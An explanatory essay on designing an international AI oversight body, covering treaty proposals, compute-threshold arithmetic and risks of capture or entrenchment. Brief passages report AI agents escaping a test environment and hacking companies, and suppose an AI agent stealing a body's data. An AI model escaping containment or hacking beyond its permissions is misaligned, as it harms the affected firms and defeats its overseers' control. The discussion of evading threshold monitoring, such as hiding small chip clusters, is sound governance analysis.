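# Designing a global oversight body for dangerous technologies that can adapt without becoming a danger

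## What a global oversight body is and who is proposing one

A global oversight body is an international organisation with authority to set, monitor or enforce limits on a dangerous technology across states. Such bodies exist for nuclear energy and chemical weapons, but not for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026, more than thirty governments, several hundred scientists, the UN Secretary-General and two of the largest AI companies asked for some form of international oversight of AI.

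Most such bodies share a basic structure. States create the body by a treaty that sets its mandate, meaning the subjects it may deal with and the powers it may use on them. The countries bound by the treaty, called states parties, meet in a full assembly every year or every few years. Because the assembly is too large and meets too rarely to run the body, a smaller group of states, the governing council, makes or approves the main decisions. A permanent staff, the secretariat, does the daily work under a director-general. Some secretariats employ inspectors, who visit sites, read records, take samples and report what they find. The states on the council normally decide whether those findings amount to a breach.

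### Existing models

Four organisations are the usual points of comparison for AI:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and can report a breach to the UN Security Council.
- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that states destroy their chemical weapons, and inspects chemical plants that could make new ones.
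- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common standards for civil aviation and audits how well national authorities apply them, while the states themselves do the enforcing.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for governments. It makes no rules and has no inspectors.

The IPCC is not an oversight body by the definition above, so people who call for both "an IPCC for AI" and "an IAEA for AI" are asking for two different things. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines a separate body for each role. A Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the IPCC, would establish what experts agree on. An Advanced AI Governance Organization, with ICAO and the IAEA among its precedents, would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The paper's two other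 designs, one for sharing access to AI and one for joint safety research, involve no oversight. It leaves open whether these should be new organisations or extensions of existing ones. All of these designs are much more modest than the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership or management.

### Two ways a design can fail

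An oversight body can fail because its rules stay the same while the technology changes. Treaties are slow to amend because many governments usually have to agree to a change and then ratify it at home, while AI developers release new models every few months. Ho and colleagues wrote that rapid progress would make it difficult for a governance organisation to set standards that keep up with the risks. A body with outdated rules may go on inspecting and certifying for years without protecting anyone, because its rules do not mention the new danger.

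A body that can freely rewrite its own rules risks the opposite failure, in which someone abuses that freedom. Misuse means using the body's powers for ends outside its mandate. It could be done by a leader, a member state or an outsider, and one example is an inspector passing a company's secrets to his own government. Capture is lasting control of the body by an interest it is meant to oversee or balance, such as the AI industry or a single great power. Entrenchment means that nobody can any longer remove or change the body or the people who control it. These dangers get less attention. Ho and colleagues list the key challenges for a governance organisation as winning participation, coping with quickly changing risks and keeping an appropriate scope. Their list omits abuse of the organisation's own powers, though the concern about scope comes close to it.

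A fix for one failure can make the other worse. In an invented example, forty states sign a treaty that sets a compute threshold, a limit on the calculations used to train an AI model. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations in a training run) without the body's licence. The founders don't trust the body with discretion, so they write the number into the treaty and require all forty states to agree to any change. Within two years, developers learn to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculations, and dangerous models now fall under the limit. The states then let the governing council change the threshold by simple majority, with effect in thirty days. This works well until a bloc of states wins a majority of the council seats and lowers the threshold to 10²³ FLOP, so universities and small companies in rival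 countries need licences too. The bloc grants its own companies their licences in a week and makes the others wait a year.

The outvoted states now want unanimity back. It would have stopped the bloc from moving the threshold, but it would also freeze the threshold again. And if the bloc agrees to unanimity after it has moved the threshold, any one of its members can block a correction. So a body can suffer from both failures at once, with outdated rules that also serve whoever last had the power to write them.

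The speed in this example is plausible. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, though cheaper chips may account for part of that. The example also doesn't prove that majority voting is a mistake, since founders can add safeguards. They can require a qualified majority (a threshold above half, sometimes counted separately in two or more groups of states), cap how far the council may change a number in one year, or add a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the states renew it. Each safeguard protects against abuse but either slows the body down or risks interrupting its work.

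### The proposals of 2026

The most far-reaching request came early from the AI industry. In June 2026, as Gizmodo reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an international organisation should let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.) Its rival Anthropic had written the week before that slowing global development would probably be good, if it were possible. In July, staff from several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing development, according to Fortune (2026), but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

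That same month OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported hacking by their own models. These incidents gave governments a concrete reason to act, and nearly every later proposal refers to them.

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the United Nations, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders, from twenty countries and the European Commission, signed it at the launch. They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate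 standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The proposal's wording is weaker, because an institution that "enables" verification might only develop methods for others to use, whereas IAEA inspectors do the verifying themselves. The Swiss outlet cash.ch, in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself, which goes beyond what the leaders signed. Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)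 that the statement creates no agency, names no thresholds and sets up no mandatory testing regime.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the launch signatories. The absence of the United States and China is the most serious, because the leading developers work there, and without those countries the institution's standards would cover few of the companies they are meant for. The day after the launch, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026) in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Britain has since moved closer to Norway, one of the sponsors, but not to the institution. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 November, the two governments promise more dialogue on international AI governance, but they take on no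 legal obligations and do not mention a new body.

Some critics thought the leaders had asked for the wrong thing. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights organisation, told reporters that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed, as cash.ch reported. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, similarly called for every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to shut out companies that do not comply. The point about time is strong, and national law is the only thing that could bind a developer this year. But it serves some countries much better than others. The United States can license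 a training run in California, while Kenya, which signed the statement, can only refuse the product. That would do little to protect Kenya from a system that escapes during testing.

The American government chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, but on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title covers today's systems too. Under the accord each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor and puts a board committee in charge of the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it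 is not legally enforceable, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* in Hindustan Times. It also doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, according to *US AI accord* in Business Standard. The signatories left room for future laws. For now the accord gives nobody any authority, so it carries almost no risk of abused authority, and a company that stops complying faces no legal penalty under it.

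Two weeks later, a group of scientists argued in an open letter that voluntary commitments were not enough. The letter, dated 13 October, had 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. It covers "cyber-capable" models, which can carry out cyberattacks. The dpa-AFX article *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes its three recommendations. Developers should immediately adopt strong containment and initially keep these models physically disconnected from outside networks. An international body should then standardise safer ways of giving the models access and keep a record of containment failures. Developers would have to report those failures to the body, and the public would eventually learn of them.

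This institution would be narrower than the one in the leaders' statement, and closer to ICAO than to the IAEA. It would write standards and collect accident reports, but the recommendations do not provide for inspectors or penalties. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents show engineering failures more than any threat to human existence, as CNA reported in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories partly agree, calling some of the breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun's diagnosis gives little reason to reject this proposal, since aviation deals with engineering failures through shared standards and a register of accidents. Henna Virkkunen,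 the European Union's technology chief, objected more directly, telling Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient for the risks from rogue systems.

CNA also reported that, two days before the letter appeared, the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Foreign evaluators had depended on the host government's permission, which it could withdraw. An international body would depend on the same permission for its verification work unless its treaty gave it a right of access.

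The latest step is the Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. By then 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026). *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he wanted the framework within a year. He leaves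 office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

Countries would use the framework to build up their own safety institutions, not to create a global oversight body. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," said Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, according to Global Issues. His reason was that countries have unequal capacity. He said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six. The summit's organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments and investors to put more money into AI capacity in the Global South. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, but it can only advise.

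The proposals therefore leave the constitution of an AI body almost entirely open. Researchers have drafted whole treaties, but the leaders' statement does not specify who would sit on a council, how it would vote, what inspectors could demand or how a state could leave. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, raised one of these questions in Bridgetown when she said that small states often have no chance to give their view on rules that affect them. Another open question is who would define the capability thresholds that trigger a meeting of states, and revise them as AI systems change. Definitions written into the treaty will become outdated, but if the founders leave them to a council, they will have to consider who might one day hold the majority there.

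## Estimating how fast the body's rules will go out of date

Treaty definitions go out of date because they rely on proxies. Inspectors cannot measure danger itself, so they measure something that usually goes along with it, and the treaty limits that. The IAEA counts and weighs nuclear material because its members are worried about bombs, and most AI proposals count the calculations used in training as a proxy for what the trained model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit models by capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits computation instead.

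A proxy works as long as its relation to the danger stays the same. In AI, better algorithms and data keep changing that relation, as in the example of the forty states, where dangerous models came to fall below the threshold. The body can correct that by lowering the threshold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a later stage, when training a dangerous model takes so little computation that someone can do it on a few chips no inspector knows about. Lowering the threshold doesn't help then, because the body first has to find the chips.

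### The arithmetic of one draft treaty

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published their draft treaty in November 2025. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who plans a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it and wait for approval. States must bring their AI chips into declared facilities under inspection, but anyone may keep a cluster with the capacity of up to 16 H100s outside them. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit on clusters supports the limit on training, since a cheat with only 16 H100s should need an impractically long time to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

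One H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. The time for a run at the banned level is therefore:

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 731 days

That is two years. A run of 10²² FLOP takes 7.3 days. No real training run keeps its chips fully busy, but Scher and colleagues get the same figures by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, on chips that are busy half the time.

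Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer needs only a ninth as much, about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, to match a model that took 10²⁴ when the treaty was drafted. The small cluster can do that in 81 days, and the run is no longer banned. The developer would still have to report it, but could evade that rule by hiding 16 chips for less than three months. After about 4.2 years, the computation needed falls to 10²² FLOP, and anyone with such a cluster can legally train the model in a week without telling the body.

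The general formula is short:

years until the rule loses its effect = log(margin) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

The margin is the factor by which the required computation must fall before the rule stops working. Here it is 10²⁴ ÷ 10²², or 100. The results for several rates of improvement are:

| Yearly fall in required computation | Time on 16 H100s after two years | Time until the requirement reaches 10²² FLOP |
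|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 81 days | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 20 days | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 7 days | 2.0 years |
| 16 times | 3 days | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 5 hours | 1.1 years |

Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. The last column shows how long that buffer takes to shrink by a factor of 100, not when a catastrophe would happen. That time starts when they choose the threshold, not when the treaty enters into force, so slow negotiations use up part of the buffer before the body exists.

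One of the draft's limits already has hardly any margin. The draft bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and many of them are free to download. But 16 H100s reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. If the downloaded model fits into the cluster's memory, the cluster's owner can break this rule unobserved with today's algorithms.

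The body can't keep lowering the limits forever, either. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, Scher and colleagues write, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor has to shrink threefold each year to give the same assurance. A 16-chip threshold would fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. They already expect clusters of under 100 chips to be difficult to find. Below one chip, inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers, which they consider morally undesirable even if it were feasible. This is why the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. A fast procedure for changing the limits can keep them useful for a few years, but if progress continues the body will eventually need a different proxy.

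The table leaves out cheaper hardware, which adds to the problem. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the performance a developer gets per calculation from the number of calculations a dollar buys. When chip prices fall, many more people can own the equivalent of 16 H100s, even though the chips themselves get no faster.

### How uncertain the rates are

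The MIRI draft's figure of three times a year comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates of this kind, all between roughly three and four times a year. One of them is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

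Newer work gives a higher estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability. (This is Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, not the Ho whose institutional designs appeared earlier.) They then estimated how much capability rises when a developer uses more computation with the same methods, and how much it rises over a year with computation held constant. Dividing the second by the first implies that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six a year. The first quantity is the weak part, because they could estimate it from only three families of Meta's Llama models. One family implies a factor of four a year and another twenty, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

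The highest estimates measure catch-up, meaning how quickly the computation needed to reproduce a capability falls once someone has demonstrated it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a series of capability levels and, for each one, fits a line through the models that set a new low for the computation needed to reach it. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average using weights the author chose by judgement falls by a factor of about 60. Catch-up is the right quantity to use because a threshold fails when a known capability comes to need little computation. But each line rests on only a handful of models, and the slopes range from a factor of 2 to about 30,000 a year. In the discussion below the full version of the post, a critic called the method unreliable and pointed out that developers increasingly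 tune their models to the tests, but still forecast a thirteenfold fall over the following year for one capability level. The author expected a factor of 20, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about ten times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It warns that the evidence is poor, because companies rarely publish how much computation they used and tests become too easy within a year or two. The table gives two years for the best guess, 6.6 years for the low end of the range, and 1.2 years for the high end.

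All these rates come from a world without a treaty, and a ban on large training runs might itself slow the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measures to two changes that pay off more at larger scale: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If developers may not scale up, they lose much of that benefit. However, Epoch AI notes that this result extrapolates from small experiments by five orders of magnitude. An earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), gives less reason for hope. It examines 36 innovations used in two leading models and finds that developers could have made half of them with only eight H100s. Both findings can be true, since researchers under a cap could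 go on inventing while gaining less from each invention. Developers could also train small models on the output of existing large ones, which a cap on new training does little to stop.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. A similar step would cut the time the small cluster needs from two years to about 100 days, perhaps before the body learned of it. A designer who plans for a steady threefold fall is therefore relying on one of the literature's more optimistic assumptions about how long the rules will last.

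### How long institutions have taken

The IAEA needed about six years to agree on a repair after its best-known failure, and the repair is still incomplete. Iraq had promised in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared and found that the accounts balanced. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly on the same site that the inspectors visited. They found out only in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them far wider access. The accounts had failed as a proxy for whether Iraq was keeping its promise, because they did not cover the material and plants that Iraq had not declared.

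In 1997 the IAEA's board of governors approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text for a second agreement between the agency and each state. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so that they can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains. But each state has to accept it separately. Australia did so within three months of the board approving its agreement. The board approved Algeria's in 2004, but Algeria didn't sign it until 2018 and still hadn't brought it into force at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*.

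By then 137 states had both agreements in force and 47 had only the older one, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. States can legally refuse the newer one, the additional protocol. Hiroshima for Peace quotes a draft NPT conference text that calls joining "the sovereign decision of any State", and notes that Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard. When a state does accept the protocol, the agency still needs time to evaluate that state. According to an EU statement to the board, the agency has concluded for 75 states that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and is still evaluating another 63 that have the protocol in force.

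The wait has been much longer for the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can do little more than complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992. In 1995 diplomats in Geneva began to negotiate a system of declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States announced that no amendment could make the draft acceptable. It argued that visits would rarely catch a determined cheat but could expose biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. The talks ended, and the convention still has no inspectors.

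Its central ban has aged well, though, because it covers any germ or toxin that a state holds without a peaceful reason, including organisms that nobody could have engineered in 1975. A rule based on purpose can outlast several generations of technology, but checking it means judging intentions. A limit in FLOP is easier to check but goes out of date within a few years. An AI treaty can combine the two, as the MIRI draft does, with a broad prohibition in its text and numerical limits that the body revises.

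### Does haste lock in bad rules?

The objection to founding an AI body as soon as possible because of these delays is that hurried negotiators will agree on whatever is easiest, and that states will then be unable to correct it. The history of nuclear testing supports this objection. Scher and colleagues recall that the 1963 treaty left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. The nuclear powers went on testing underground for decades, and the comprehensive ban opened for signature in 1996 has still not entered into force. The IAEA's focus on declared material was also an early compromise, and it lasted until Iraq exposed its weakness.

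The IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention had similar shocks within about a year of each other, and the IAEA recovered better. It already had inspectors, a budget and a board that could approve a new standard text. The members of the convention had to create all of this, and one powerful state was enough to stop them. This suggests that an institution with poor rules is easier to improve than a treaty with no institution, though two cases can't prove it, especially since a germ laboratory is harder to inspect than a uranium plant.

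A later council could also correct a threshold that was set too low by raising it, although companies and researchers would lose useful work in the meantime. But if a threshold set too high lets someone train a dangerous model, the council cannot reverse that. Barnett points out that a leading open model takes up about one terabyte, small enough to copy easily, so no state could prove to the others that it had deleted every copy. He also rates continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. Since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, he recommends acting before it seems close.

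His argument is strong where errors on the strict side are temporary, but they may not be. In the invented example of the forty states, the bloc that lowered the threshold profited from it and had a strong reason to keep it low. The objection is therefore a reason to keep guesses out of the parts of a treaty that are hardest to amend, but not a reason to wait. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and let the body's technical staff propose changes.

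### Comparing two lengths of time

A designer can use the formula above to estimate how long each number in a draft will keep its effect. The designer can also estimate how long the body would need to change that number, counting from when the technology shifts to when inspectors apply the new rule in the last state that matters, which may be long after the vote.

Suppose the staff take six months to notice a change, the council takes six months to agree, national parliaments need a year to pass laws, and owners need four months to move their chips. The total is 28 months, or about 2.3 years. With a margin of 100, the rule lasts long enough if the required computation falls threefold each year (4.2 years), barely lasts if it falls sixfold (2.6 years), and fails if it falls tenfold (2.0 years). The designer should run the comparison at both the best guess and the fast end of the plausible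 range, because a late correction may come after the harm.

A quick decision shortens only part of the delay. Under the MIRI draft, the director-general can make an urgent change to a threshold immediately for thirty days, subject to the council's later approval. But the draft also gives states 120 days from the start of the treaty to find their chip clusters and bring them into declared facilities, and a much lower cluster limit would probably require a similar effort. If the necessary computation falls by a factor of 60 each year, it falls almost fourfold in 120 days, so the new limit would have to fit the technology expected at the end of that period.

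The founders can also calculate the margin they need from the delay they expect, by raising the yearly improvement factor to the power of the delay in years. For a delay of 28 months, the margin is about 13 if the improvement is threefold a year, 65 if it is sixfold and 215 if it is tenfold. If the draft's margin is smaller, they can shorten the procedure or start with stricter limits, though stricter limits would bring more harmless research under inspection. With a delay like the IAEA's six years, they would need a margin of 729 at threefold improvement a year and a million at tenfold.

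## Identifying how the body could become a danger

The dangers of an oversight body are easiest to sort by who would cause the harm, because each kind of abuser would use different powers and leave different signs. Under the MIRI draft treaty, officials would know where the world's AI chips are, approve medium-sized training runs and monitor the people able to advance the field, probably thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. Scher and colleagues themselves say that an authoritarian could misuse the centralised infrastructure, the monitoring and the tracking of researchers.

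| Who does the harm | Power they abuse | First visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| The body's own leaders | Emergency orders, appointments, the choice of whom to inspect | Repeated emergency orders, transfers of inspectors after unwelcome findings, late audits |
| One dominant state | The money, staff and intelligence it supplies | Inspections that follow its foreign policy, findings based on evidence only it has seen |
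| A bloc acting together | Votes on thresholds, licences and penalties | The same majority in every vote, longer waits for licences in some countries than in others |
| The regulated firms | Technical knowledge, influence over standards and tests | Staff moving between firms and secretariat, standards only the largest firms can afford |
| Whoever steals its data or tools | Chip registers, inspection reports, model files, monitoring software | Unexplained access to files, sites that seem to know when inspectors are coming |

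Because a director-general commands no army, abuse by the body's own leaders would mostly look like routine administrative decisions, such as which site to visit first, whose application to delay and whom to promote. Emergency powers are the most tempting to abuse. In the MIRI draft, an emergency change to a threshold lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, but a leader could make rules alone by issuing a new order each time one lapsed. Five such orders in a row would be a reason to investigate, though a single order would not be proof of abuse.

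A dominant state can usually misuse the body without breaking its rules. If it provides most of the intelligence about hidden chips, inspectors will search the places it identifies and miss those it leaves out. It can also use inspections as cover for spying. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence services had spied on Iraq through UN weapons inspections. Weaker states can misuse a shared system too. Some governments have used Interpol notices to pursue their opponents abroad.

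The forty-state example showed what a bloc could do with a majority, but two countries may be enough to abuse the body's powers. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the first members of the executive council, and the coalition they lead can impose sanctions or stronger measures on countries that refuse to comply. The two could keep using their existing models while stopping everyone else from catching up, and call this enforcement. Scher and colleagues deliberately keep the council small so that it can adapt the rules quickly, but its small size also makes this abuse easier.

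AI companies would have influence because they understand their models better than any inspector. The MIRI draft lets inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. A company that helped write the whitelist could include its own methods and leave out a competitor's. A regulator with strict rules is therefore not necessarily independent, since a large company may welcome a costly standard that ruins its smaller rivals.

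The body's records would be a target for theft because they would hold in one place information that a spy would otherwise have to collect in dozens of countries. In 2018, the Dutch government expelled four Russian military intelligence officers, accusing them of trying to hack the OPCW's network from a car parked nearby. The intruder might also be an AI agent, as in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. An attacker with a stolen chip register would know which buildings to sabotage. Theft is the hardest abuse to notice because the body still has the file after someone copies it.

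Most of these signs have an innocent explanation. If a powerful state's rivals really are cheating, an honest body will inspect them more often. An outsider can distinguish this from bias only by comparing cases, such as whether the body followed up equally good tips about that state's allies. That requires records of the inspections the body did not carry out as well as those it did.

### Why entrenchment may be the worst outcome

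States can recover from most of these abuses by dismissing a director-general, resetting a threshold or replacing a compromised computer system. Entrenchment removes their ability to correct the body, so later mistakes become permanent too.

The economist Bryan Caplan described the extreme case in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake their subjects through an official ideology, police terror and control of the economy. Caplan asks why the main ones of the twentieth century did not last longer. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China became milder after Stalin and Mao died, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan doubts that misery caused the change, since both regimes were very secure while they starved millions of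 people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

Rival countries matter in both explanations because they can defeat a regime and can show its officials that people elsewhere are richer and happier. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea has done, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate without that risk, and none of its future leaders would have seen a better way to live. Technology might also solve the problem of succession. Caplan mentions brain scans and genetic tests that screen out doubters, and drugs or treatments that keep the leader alive.

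Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. His estimate rises to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number does not fall. These are personal judgements, which he offers despite what he calls the "complexity and guesswork" of the question. In a 2008 Econlib post, he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger, and that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously.

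The gap between the two conditional figures is more informative than the figures themselves. Caplan thinks a world state is 250 times as likely to end this way as a world that keeps all its countries. An AI oversight body would abolish no country, so the 0.1% figure would apply unless the body grew into something like a state. Caplan thinks such growth is possible, and gives the example of a global environmental agency with enough power to do its job. Because environmental rules affect the whole economy, the agency would run much of its members' domestic policy and might become a political union, as the European Economic Community became the European Union. AI rules could spread in a similar way once most industries depend on AI.

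The historical evidence for all this is thin. Caplan himself treats the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation, and he notes that ordinary dictatorships have lasted even with freer countries around them. North Korea's ruling family has held power for more than 75 years with South Korea next door. *Singleton*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong about the risks of a single world government, looks for evidence from societies that had no rivals, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. It finds no good example of a large, recent democracy in isolation, the case that would matter most. The post also questions whether states naturally drift towards dictatorship, since several despotic regimes improved from within, but the regimes it names all had rivals.

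80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism by any route at below 1% over roughly the next century. It calls this estimate highly simplified and very uncertain. The estimate is consistent with Caplan's 5%, which covers a much longer period.

Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The comparison depends on the regime lasting forever, because every totalitarian regime that has fallen left survivors who could rebuild, and extinction leaves none. The designer of an oversight body also has a more practical reason to fear entrenchment. Subordinates in a totalitarian state are afraid to report bad news, and Caplan says this is partly why Stalin ignored the evidence that Hitler was about to invade. If an AI body's leaders could not be removed and they punished inspectors for unwelcome findings, the inspectors would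 stop reporting the dangers that the body exists to find.

### The loss of exit

Ilya Somin, a legal scholar who favours free trade and open borders, bases his case against world government on the right to leave. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he calls emigration "voting with your feet" and considers it better in some ways than an election. A single ballot almost never changes who governs, but a person who emigrates gets a different government and so has a reason to choose carefully. Nobody could emigrate from a world government. Somin also worries about strong forms of global governance short of a world state, which he thinks might be more dangerous than an open world government because voters would be slower to notice them.

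He adds that small risks accumulate. He writes that if a democratic world government had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year, the chance over a century would be 37%. The correct figure is 63%, because 37% is the chance of avoiding dictatorship for the whole century (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The correction strengthens his point, but he chose the 1% as an example and did not measure it.

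If limits on AI research applied worldwide, a researcher who thought them unjust could not move to a country without them. But if such a country existed, a reckless developer could move there too. Scher and colleagues want every country to take part because development would otherwise continue wherever the rules did not apply. A body of this kind can leave citizens free to emigrate and states free to withdraw from the treaty, but it cannot offer developers a refuge from its limits without defeating its purpose.

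### The deflection dilemma

Some protective technologies are dangerous in themselves. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro gave the classic example in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), where they wrote that anyone who can use nuclear explosions to turn an asteroid away from the Earth can also turn a harmless one towards it. Aiming is more difficult, but in their view not by orders of magnitude. They calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into the Earth in 2070. Astronomers at the time knew of only about 100 large candidates, out of perhaps 2,000. If nearly all of them were mapped, an attacker might need no more than a few years to find a suitable one and redirect it.

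Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro put the natural risk of a civilisation-wrecking impact at one in a few thousand per century. They thought misuse of deflection technology was probably much more likely, though they admitted that its probability was unknown. Sagan called this the "asteroid deflection dilemma", according to Skeptic. The two astronomers thought it "wildly unrealistic at present" to give the technology only to the United Nations. They recommended surveying the sky first and building no deflection system until somebody found an asteroid that was going to hit. Since the warning time would probably be decades or more, waiting would have almost no downside.

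Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* disputes the danger. A defender only has to make the asteroid miss the Earth, whereas an attacker has to hit one small target. The attack would take months or years, during which a defender with the same technology could push the asteroid away again. Biological weapons would also be cheaper for a group that wanted to kill everyone. These are good reasons to think Sagan and Ostro overstated the risk of asteroid weapons.

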